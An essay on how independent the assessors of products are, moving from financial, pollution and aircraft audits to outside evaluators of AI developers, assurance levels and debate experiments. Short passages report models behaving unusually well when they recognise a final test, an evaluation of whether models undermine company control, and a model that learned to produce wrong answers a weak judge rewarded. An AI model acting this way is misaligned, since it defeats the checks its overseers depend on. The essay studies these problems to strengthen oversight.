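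The combined rate for the four largest firms fell from 20% in 2024 to 8% in 2025. EY credits a billion-dollar investment in technology and staff for its improvement. George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a PCAOB lawyer, is sceptical in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026). He calculates that the earlier trend would have brought the combined rate down to between 14% and 17%, and that EY's improvement would happen by chance only about once in 6,000 times. The fall may reflect changes at the PCAOB rather than better audits. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, has replaced all but one of its board members and cut its budget and staff. The PCAOB's new chair used to work at EY. Kramer suspects that the board removed some of the inspectors' findings after the firms objected, but admits he is speculating about a confidential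 process.

Outsiders have little evidence for testing his suspicion. Draft findings are secret, and the law also stops the PCAOB from publishing criticisms of a firm's quality controls unless the firm fails to address them within 12 months, as the PCAOB's 2026 report on KPMG explains. Enforcement has also weakened, with financial penalties falling by half in 2025, to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). A body that re-checks auditors therefore needs to be independent of both the audit firms and the politicians they might lobby.

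### When the manufacturer certifies its own aircraft

The Boeing 737 MAX is an extreme case because the people checking the product worked for the company that made it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long allowed manufacturers' employees to approve parts of a design on its behalf. These employees owe the FAA an honest judgement, but the manufacturer pays their salaries and manages their careers. They have more to lose by upsetting the manufacturer than an outside auditor with other clients would.

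The 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated the nose was too high. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings set it off repeatedly and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

A House of Representatives committee investigated the crashes and published its final report in September 2020. Years before the crashes, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. The committee found that several Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew about this and did not tell the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents who acted for the FAA said they had perceived undue pressure.

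Delegation was not the only cause. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and they might have deceived an inspector paid by the government just as easily. Other aircraft certified under the same kind of delegation have excellent safety records. Congress kept delegation in its 2020 reforms, but required the FAA to approve the individuals who act on its behalf and banned companies from interfering with them.

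Delegation to manufacturers continued partly because replacing it would have been expensive. Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told senators in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. Manufacturers also have engineers who know their aircraft better than any outsider does. A regulator that took back all the work without hiring comparable engineers could become more independent but less able to spot faults.

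### What client-paid auditors still get right

A certificate can have some value even when the client chose and paid the auditor. Under Gujarat's old system, auditors still reported about 17% of readings as over the limit, which must have displeased some clients. In the study by Short and colleagues, auditors paid by the factories they inspected still reported nearly six violations per audit on average. Fear of losing a licence may explain some of this honesty. Concern for reputation may also explain some of it, since Duflo and colleagues found signs that auditors known for accuracy could charge more, even in Gujarat.

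When a company pays its own auditor, a failing report is more trustworthy than a passing one, because failing a client goes against the auditor's interest. In Gujarat's old system, a pass was weak evidence of compliance, although a failure was strong evidence of pollution.

Changing auditors often can also waste what they have learned about a client. Managers of auditing companies told Short and colleagues that sending the same people back makes an audit quicker, because they know the site and staff. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year when the auditor first has to learn a client's books. The same would presumably apply to an AI developer, whose training systems and internal records take an outsider weeks to understand.

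### Which reforms have the best support

The evidence is strongest for combining random assignment of auditors, a fixed fee from a common pool and surprise re-checks. In Gujarat, this package cost roughly $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, although Duflo and colleagues say these estimates rest on strong assumptions. A regulator that adopts only part of the package, as Gujarat later did, cannot count on the same results.

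Re-checks are probably the best supported of the individual reforms. The accuracy bonus in Gujarat depended on them, and Kramer credits the PCAOB's inspections with substantially better audits since Congress created the board. Re-checks are also the easiest reform to lose, because somebody has to keep paying for work that embarrasses auditors and the firms they audit, whereas software can keep assigning auditors for years at almost no cost.

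The studies of ratings and supply chains indirectly support pooled payment, but no randomised trial has tested it alone. Brundage and colleagues list several ways to replace payment by AI developers, including a pool run by a regulator, a levy on the industry, fees from businesses that use AI in high-stakes settings, and payment by insurers. They recommend none of these for now because there is so little evidence on how well they work. A pool would do little good if developers could still choose which assessor it paid.

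Rotation has the weakest support. Gujarat already limited audit firms to three consecutive years at a plant, and false reports were common anyway. A firm that must leave one client still wants to look lenient to the next. The 4% difference Short and colleagues found is a reason to send new people to a site the firm already audits, but replacing individuals doesn't change the firm's interest in keeping the client.

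Random assignment might suit AI systems poorly if only a handful of assessors can test for a particular danger. The draw would have to be limited to those assessors, and with two or three names on the list, a developer could still guess whom to please. Re-checks could be easier than in Gujarat, where the original emissions were gone by the time the colleges arrived. A developer can keep an exact copy of the model that the assessor tested, and a second team can run the same tests on it, although they could not re-check an interview with a worried engineer in the same way.

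## How independent the outside assessors of AI companies are

Software assigns assessors to factories in Gujarat at random, but nobody does this for AI developers. Anthropic and OpenAI picked the groups that now work inside their offices. A company can also influence an assessment by paying for it, limiting what the assessor sees or asks, removing findings, or delaying their publication. Even an assessor free of these pressures may have no power to stop a dangerous release. The table compares the main arrangements in place at the end of 2026.

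| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors | UK and US institutes | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the assessor? | Anthropic | OpenAI | The government | EU law |
| Who pays? | METR's donors | Not OpenAI, for METR and Transluce | Taxpayers | Taxpayers |
| Who decides what it sees? | Anthropic | OpenAI | The developer, unless the model is public | The Commission |
| Who sets the scope? | METR, within its access | Each assessor and OpenAI together | The institute, if the developer agrees | The Commission |
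| Can the developer hold back findings? | It can redact but not veto | It can seek redactions and delays | Depends on the agreement | It can claim trade secrets |
| Can the assessor stop a release? | No | No | No | Yes, within the EU |

### METR inside Anthropic

Outside evaluators used to test a finished model shortly before its release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, Apollo Research (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do serious damage while only the company's own staff are using it. Safety also depends on the procedures around the model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every use, and a model that recognises the final test may behave unusually well. Apollo cites a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The incident arose long before any final test would have happened. Apollo is trying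 to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

Anthropic has gone furthest in this direction. On 15 October 2026 it announced that it would give six METR staff company equipment, desks and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, as Boero (2026) stressed in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require some redactions. It also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, but gives both less access and narrower publication rights than METR.

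Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among the company's requirements for an evaluator. This includes holding no shares in Anthropic and not depending on it financially or operationally. METR takes no payment from Anthropic, so it does well on financial independence. Operational independence is harder for any embedded evaluator, because it can't do its job unless the company gives it access.

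Accenture has a more ordinary conflict of interest. In December 2025 it formed a joint business group with Anthropic to help large companies adopt Claude, so even if it owns no shares in Anthropic, it earns money when businesses trust the product it is helping to assess.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. On 16 November, the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors but concluded that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce supports that conclusion in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, stating that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

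The four assessors have different jobs. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the company's control over them, and whether anyone would notice. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce has six weeks to review the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and cheating.

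Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers make improvements. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire said no. The refusal suggests some independence, but a firm whose work mainly helps its client's researchers is closer to a consultant than an auditor.

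Transluce has published its terms with OpenAI in unusual detail. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. OpenAI pays for computing but does not pay Transluce. OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests to see more, and Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report. That committee can delay a model's release, so Transluce has an indirect way to stop one.

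The most important restriction is that Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. If Apollo is right that some of the worst risks arise before release, the public will learn nothing from this pilot about the models that may matter most. The public will have to rely on the committee to act on what it reads.

Apollo can publish an OpenAI employee's claim, such as that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way, for example from logs. This protects OpenAI from an employee's faulty memory, but it also lets the company block a true statement for which no other evidence exists. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI may ask for redactions to protect confidential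 information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo calls the right to discuss the limits of its own work "meta-transparency". EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by 4 December Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, perhaps too much for Apollo to reach a definitive finding. So a reader who later sees an inconclusive report will know that restricted access may be the reason.

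### What a veto hides

METR's October agreement is a clear improvement on an earlier one, under which Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of Anthropic's claims about misalignment. A veto lets a company hide an assessor's refusals to certify, though it doesn't necessarily make the published certificates less reliable.

The assessor in the first worked example refused certificates to 26 of 100 systems, 8 of which were safe. Suppose developers can keep refusals secret, and another 100 systems of the same kind, 80 of them safe, never had an assessment. Outsiders now see 126 systems without a certificate, of which 88 are safe. A missing certificate lowers confidence in a system's safety from 80% to about 70%, whereas a published refusal would lower it to 31%. The developers of the worst systems benefit most, since outsiders can't distinguish them from developers that never hired an assessor.

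A veto can also affect the certificates themselves if an assessor softens its findings to get them published. Early in 2026, METR ran a pilot exercise on the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its need for good relations with the companies had shaped the process. Participants could withdraw without any public announcement. METR contested few redactions and left out some unflattering claims.

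That report also includes a statement that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing else important to METR's conclusions. Such a statement covers only what the companies removed, not what the assessor chose to leave out.

### What readers can learn from METR's acceleration assessment

METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic assessing how much AI is speeding up research there. It saw internal training measurements and benchmark scores for unreleased models. Brinsa reports that this was more than METR had expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask for or receive access to the unreleased models, so it relied on records and interviews.

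Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. In its main measurement, a score combining results from many benchmarks was rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny, and including models from every developer gave 1.4.

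The lower figure has at least two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do. METR also warned that progress may be slower on messy tasks that cannot be graded automatically, as Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

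METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed, with much less confidence, that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If the pace of progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. METR's best guesses fit that statement, although METR said the public report understated the overall acceleration. Readers could also have taken "less than a factor of two" to mean a much smaller speedup, such as 1.2.

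METR reported Anthropic's reason for the redactions, which was that the details could speed up other developers, but did not endorse it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it all. Two careful assessors might therefore reach different conclusions from the same material.

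METR admitted that the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". But Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. So the company and its assessor do not seriously dispute that AI is speeding up the work, and readers can be fairly confident that it is.

The size of the effect is much less certain. Outsiders can study the scores of released models, but METR said that newer, unreleased ones made a lasting change look more plausible than a one-time jump, and only METR and Anthropic can see that evidence. METR's incentives don't show whether its claim is reliable either. In Gujarat, a failing report was convincing because it went against the auditor's interest. METR embarrassed Anthropic, its host, by saying that the public report understated the acceleration.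 But this was two weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public, and investors may have welcomed the news that its models were improving twice as fast.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that confidential audits suit AI poorly at this stage. Accountants can audit a company's books in private because they largely agree on how to do it. Researchers haven't yet agreed on how to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so an auditor's private verdict is mostly a judgement call. Confidentiality also keeps other researchers from using the evidence to develop better methods.

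The argument for publishing is persuasive for evidence about how safe a model is, but weaker for details of how to train models faster, because publishing those could speed up what METR was measuring. For those details, a second assessor with the same access would be a better remedy, although Anthropic would have to agree to it.

### Donors, friends and the next invitation

METR is funded by donations. AI companies also give it free access to their models, which has some value to an organisation of its size because it uses them for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Donors who fund METR because they worry about AI might also prefer an alarming report to a dull one, which is a reason for caution when METR raises an alarm. There is no public sign that any donor has tried to influence a result.

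Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Under the stricter rules for accountants, an auditor who had lived with or dated someone at the client would normally have to step aside, and Gyges suspects that similar rules might disqualify METR altogether. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff for the job and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

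The criticism about authority is the hardest to answer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. But a bank can't ask its supervisor to leave, while Anthropic decides whether to invite METR's six people back. Gyges was writing a month before Anthropic announced its terms, which include a promise not to veto publication. That promise answers part of the objection, because it would allow METR to publish a harsh report, but Anthropic could still choose not to invite METR back afterwards.

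Social ties are harder to judge. People who understand how a frontier model is trained have often worked with, studied with or befriended others who do, so a strict ban on such ties might leave independent assessors who can't follow the evidence. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said of METR's arrangement that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. A more modest rule would stop people from assessing close friends' teams. METR has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose any conflict it can't remove. OpenAI's protocols include disclosures and cooling-off periods for its assessors.

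METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so it could keep operating if it fell out with one of them. But the others would notice a harsh report on one company, and if it made them less willing to give METR access, the harm to METR would be several times greater. If only a few organisations can do this work, a company can't easily replace METR, which gives METR some bargaining power. That may explain how it got better terms in October than it had earlier in the year.

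### Government assessors and political pressure

Government institutes avoid some of these problems, because developers neither choose nor pay them. Britain has the AI Security Institute, and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Neither can force a developer to hand over an unreleased model, so Anthropic broke no law when it declined to submit its latest model to the British institute in September. The institutes don't need permission to test models whose weights are public, such as those from the Chinese company DeepSeek that CAISI tested in 2025.

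The European Commission has much stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It can demand documents and access to a model, which may include source code, and can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

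Besides access, assessors need people who understand what they find. METR gives technical help to the Commission's AI Office and works with the British institute, so even assessors with legal powers draw on the same small group of experts. If the Commission and METR agreed that a model was safe, their agreement might be weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected assessors. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so the Commission may struggle to examine models that a company uses only internally.

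A government assessor can also come under pressure from its own government. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and dropped some topics from its remit, including bias. On the same day it announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using Claude in public services. In June 2025 the United States renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and put more emphasis on helping American companies compete. In April 2026 CAISI was about to get another director, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, which also criticised the quality of government testing.

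Ministers control the institutes' budgets, senior appointments and much of what they publish, and they also want AI companies to invest in their countries. The US government replaced most of the board of the body that re-checks financial audits, even though that body had a legal mandate and its own funding. CAISI has less protection. None of this shows that a minister has changed a test result. New governments are entitled to set new priorities, and a change of name is weak evidence about how an institute runs its tests.

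Political pressure can also make an assessor too harsh. CAISI found DeepSeek's models less capable and less secure than American ones. It may well have been right, but it is part of the Commerce Department, which also promotes exports of American AI. CAISI would be more credible when praising a Chinese model or criticising an American one. The European Commission faces pressure to be too lenient, because it regulates mostly American companies while negotiating trade with a US government that dislikes European technology rules.

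Because government assessors face political pressure, it seems better to use them alongside other assessors than to rely on them alone or exclude them. A nonprofit may be lenient to keep a company's cooperation, and an official may be lenient to keep a minister's. Since their reasons differ, agreement between them is stronger evidence than agreement between two nonprofits that want the same company to invite them back, provided the official and the nonprofit did not rely on the same people.

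### The White House accord and the Illinois law

The White House accord of September 2026 contained four commitments but no dates. In December the six companies that had signed it agreed on deadlines. By the end of the year they are to hire an external auditor, appoint an internal team to monitor safety, and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. Stan notes that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

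A company could therefore keep its promise by signing a contract on December 31. It would also have a lot of freedom over whom to hire, because the accord defines neither a qualified assessor nor independence. This complaint comes from Desai, whose firm sells assessments, but anyone can check it by reading the accord. Without a definition, it is unclear whether Accenture is independent enough to audit Anthropic, or whether Goodfire's work for OpenAI counts as an audit. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI has already presented its four agreements as meeting its commitments under the accord.

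Illinois's SB 315, signed into law in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. This is better than a voluntary pledge, because a company can't drop the audit when it becomes inconvenient. But Gujarat's factories were also legally required to have audits, and those audits were unreliable until someone other than the factory chose the auditor, paid the fee and re-checked the readings. If developers in Illinois can pick and pay their own auditors, the law's requirement that audits be independent will have to achieve what all three reforms did in Gujarat. Some bills would have governments license the auditors, which could at least keep out the incompetent ones.

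### Four levels of assurance

Anyone told that a company has passed an audit also needs to know how thorough the audit was. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe this. At AAL-1, assessors examine particular systems for a limited time and trust much of the information the company gives them. At AAL-2 and AAL-3, they examine more of the company, with progressively deeper access and less reliance on its word. AAL-4 is continuous verification that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the assessors.

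Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They do not think AAL-3 and AAL-4 are feasible yet. To reach AAL-4, an assessor would need ways to confirm, without relying on the developer's own records, that the developer had disclosed every large training run, for instance.

Transluce's six-week pilot fits AAL-1 fairly well. METR's acceleration assessment had more access to staff and confidential data but looked at only one type of risk, so it seems about right to call it a partial AAL-2 audit. It fell far short of AAL-4 because METR depended on records that Anthropic supplied and would have had trouble noticing if some were missing.

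The levels would have helped readers distinguish METR's two recent reviews of Anthropic, but they are less helpful for judging independence. An assessor might see everything it asked for and still soften its report to keep its access to the company. And when a company redacts most of the evidence, readers have to trust the assessor about both the level and the verdict.

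## Adversarial review as a source of credibility

Readers who cannot check an assessor's verdict can still ask whether anyone who wanted to refute it has succeeded. A witness's testimony is more credible if it holds up under hostile questioning, and safety claims can gain credibility in the same way. In an adversarial review, the examiner benefits from finding the claim false. Examiners might be competitors, campaigners, or hackers paid for each flaw they find.

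A critic's failure to find a fault is good evidence of safety only if the critic had a good chance of finding one in an unsafe system. Suppose a critic would find and publish a fault in 70% of unsafe systems and in no safe ones. If the critic finds nothing, the likelihood ratio is 1/0.3, or about 3.3, which raises confidence that the system is safe from 80% to 93%. If the critic can read only the developer's public statements and would catch 10% of unsafe systems, finding nothing gives a ratio of about 1.1 and raises confidence to only 82%.

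A critic's accusation deserves no more trust than the developer's denial, because the critic gains from exaggerating. The accusation becomes useful when someone else can check it.

### When rivalry brings out the truth

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) works out when a decision maker can rely on people who each want a particular decision. In the model, these people can leave facts out but cannot lie, because the decision maker can verify anything they say.

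Suppose a developer runs ten safety tests on a model, and the model fails three. The developer wants a regulator's approval, so it shows only the seven passes. A regulator who knows that there were ten tests and that the developer wants approval can treat the missing three as failures, and doesn't need a critic. A naive regulator who takes the seven passes at face value approves an unsafe model. Another interested party may not help, because a company that plans to build products on the model would also keep quiet. But a rival that knows all ten results and wants the regulator to refuse approval will disclose the three failures, so even the naive regulator will know about them.

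The general argument is by contradiction. Suppose the decision maker is about to make a choice that the full facts would not support. If some party knows those facts and prefers the choice they do support, it gains by disclosing them, so it will. Gentzkow and Kamenica restate the condition as a requirement that, whatever the truth is, someone who can reveal it wants it known.

AI meets these conditions in some cases but not others. Outsiders can verify a transcript or a test score, but not a judgement that a future catastrophe is unlikely. When parties can distort the truth but face some penalty for it, even strongly opposed parties may leave the decision maker only partly informed.

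On most questions, campaigners want to publicize alarming facts and companies that sell AI want to publicize reassuring ones. Rival developers are less dependable critics than they seem, because a scandal at one company can lead to regulation of all of them.

Access is the condition that fails most often. Competitors, journalists and campaigners would gain from refuting a developer's claim but rarely see its internal evidence. Employees and invited assessors see some of it but may need the company's permission to publish. Sceptical readers can't assume the worst about missing evidence, because careful companies also keep secrets and outsiders often don't know which tests exist. METR's table of the Anthropic evidence it could not discuss was useful because it at least showed readers what was missing.

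### Debates in front of a weaker judge

Researchers have tested a version of this idea with AI models. In 2018 Irving and colleagues proposed having two models argue for opposite answers before a judge, either a human or a weaker model, on the theory that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie. Experiments usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. The judge in consultancy is in roughly the same position as someone reading a developer's own safety report.

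In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked judges two-choice questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. The debaters argued for three rounds and could quote the story, and a tool marked each quotation that matched the text exactly. AI judges chose the right answer 76% of the time after a debate and 54% after hearing one advocate. For human judges, the figures were 88% and 78%.

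Judges became more accurate when both debaters grew more persuasive, but less accurate when a lone advocate did. If the same holds for safety reports, more persuasive AI writing makes an unopposed report less trustworthy and a properly contested one more so. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the errors in earlier experiments with human judges to the lone advocate obscuring the relevant evidence.

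Debate helped less when the judge already had all the information. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions, and it beat consultancy on all of them. But on tasks with no hidden text, judges did about as well answering on their own. Consultancy was also a weak baseline, because the lone advocate had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

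Kenton and colleagues therefore also let the advocate choose which answer to defend. Judges then believed it about as often when it was wrong as when it was right, so convincing them had a likelihood ratio of about 1. Judges were much better at noticing a wrong choice when an opponent argued back.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) clarifies when a critic helps. A judge assessed a stronger model's solution to a programming or logic problem, and a critic could agree or disagree with the solution. In three of five model pairings, the critic raised a combined score for recognising right and wrong solutions by 7 to 16 points, mostly because judges accepted fewer wrong ones. In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of checking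 it. Further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable, so one good critique gave most of the benefit.

A critic can also learn to manipulate the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker model, the judge, as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6%. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%. But in early trials the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words per critique fixed this, although it left less room for complicated objections.

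*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent of these experiments, which used 507 people as judges. The experiment covered ten unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life, and was designed so that about half the judges started with a mistaken view of the topic. The table gives the percentage of correct answers without and with help.

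| Experiment | Judges | One advocate | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | AI models | 48 → 54 | 48 → 76 |
| Khan and colleagues | People | 60 → 78 | 60 → 88 |
| Carro and colleagues | People | 51 → 49 | 41 → 58 |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | 84 → 77 | 85 → 79 |

People judged more accurately after a debate, but 58% is not far above chance, and with roughly a hundred people in each condition the size of the gain is uncertain. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, brought accuracy to 65%. Debate had less consistent effects on AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered that of Gemma, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. When copies of one model discussed a case, those in the minority were more likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern.

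The large gains in Khan's experiment depended on debaters who had read a story the judge hadn't and could prove their claims by quoting it. In disputes about AI safety, the judge also hasn't seen the underlying evidence, but usually neither has anyone except the developer. A critic without access to that evidence can point out that an argument is weak, but has nothing to quote against it.

### METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk reports

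Written safety arguments let critics dispute specific claims. In industries such as nuclear power, companies set out a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence to the conclusion that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Similarly, the misalignment chapter of Anthropic's August 2026 report rests on eight numbered claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that it has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong. A critic who disputes one claim can then ask how much of the conclusion still holds without it. The chapter also lists its own limitations and includes a review by Claude, though a review by a model the company trained adds little credibility.

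METR has reviewed several such arguments. In its March *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly but could have analysed some of it further. In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's February argument about AI that automates research. It questioned the argument's use of a survey, because its own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to similar questions. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of the work. Because METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the report, it published one review of the original text and another that took the expected changes into account, with an appendix on the differences, so readers could see which objections a revision would answer.

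The dispute in November was about the same kind of speed-up. Anthropic had publicly written "not yet by a factor of 2", although its confidential estimate was only just below two. Brinsa reports that METR calculated from figures in the confidential version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic had some basis for its wording, since it thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low.

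This is close to the situation that Milgrom and Roberts describe. A statement that was accurate by the company's own estimate could mislead a reader who took it at face value, and METR, which had seen the underlying numbers, corrected the impression. The correction came twelve weeks after the report, and only because Anthropic had given METR the numbers and the right to publish its conclusion. METR is also a fairly mild adversary, because although finding a mistake improves its reputation for rigour, it needs Anthropic's cooperation for the next review. Even so, METR's agreement that catastrophic risks from the July models were low is more convincing because its criticism shows that it does not approve everything.

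Critics without access can still find things a company has disclosed but not emphasised. Most press coverage of the August report led with Anthropic's decision to raise its rating of the risk from misalignment. The Next Web thought the most serious disclosure was in a later chapter, where Anthropic said that for eleven months its bioweapon filters had not covered its contractors' chats. AI makes this sort of criticism easier, because a model can search a long report for such passages in minutes.

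### Staff who leave and speak out

Former employees have seen internal evidence and no longer need the company's goodwill. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling very powerful future AI, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Around the same time it emerged that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left OpenAI, had refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. He expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped such agreements for most former staff and said it would not take back their shares.

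Kokotajlo's refusal was a costly signal and good evidence that he was sincere, because somebody who did not believe the criticism would hardly have risked so much money to be free to make it. He could still have been wrong. Some people who leave also have a stake in the argument. Leike, for example, joined Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, within weeks of leaving.

Resignations alone are hard to interpret. A company with thousands of employees will probably have a few who leave in alarm even if it is careful, and those who leave satisfied seldom say so publicly. A specific accusation, such as that the company skipped a certain test before a release, is more useful because a journalist or regulator can ask for the test's records. But the more specific an accusation is, the more likely it is to reveal something the employee promised to keep secret. In June 2024, thirteen current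 and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking companies to let staff raise such concerns. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections mostly cover reports of illegal acts, while the law did not yet regulate many of the risks that worried them.

### More real flaws and more false alarms

AI has made both safety reports and criticism easier to produce, and some of the criticism is excellent. In July 2026, Adam Kues of the security firm Searchlight Cyber used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to audit the entire source code of WordPress, which runs many of the world's websites. *GPT-5.6 Found an Attack Path from Anonymous Visitor to WordPress Administrator* (2026) describes the resulting attack, which lets a visitor without an account take control of a site. Other people could test the finding, so its credibility did not depend on the reputation of Kues or the model.

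According to Searchlight Cyber, attackers were exploiting the flaw less than two days after the patch came out. The firm also says its own customers had begun protecting themselves earlier, though it has a commercial interest in saying so. Critics of AI models face a similar problem, because publishing a way around a model's safeguards proves that the workaround exists but also tells people how to use it.

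The results were much worse for curl, a free program that many other products use to transfer data. The project offered a cash bounty to anyone who reported a security flaw. In January 2026 it received seven reports within sixteen hours, bringing the year's total to 20, according to ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, ended the bounty that month. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project blamed incentives to "find and make up 'problems' in bad faith".

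Some of the AI-assisted reports that curl received were good. According to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred that had led to corrections. A ban on AI, if he could have enforced it, would have blocked these along with the rubbish.

The difficulty was the cost of telling good reports from bad ones. Suppose a project receives 200 reports, each takes three hours to check, and 5% are valid. The reviewers spend 600 hours and find ten real flaws, or 60 hours for each. In general,

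hours per valid finding = hours per report / share of reports that are valid

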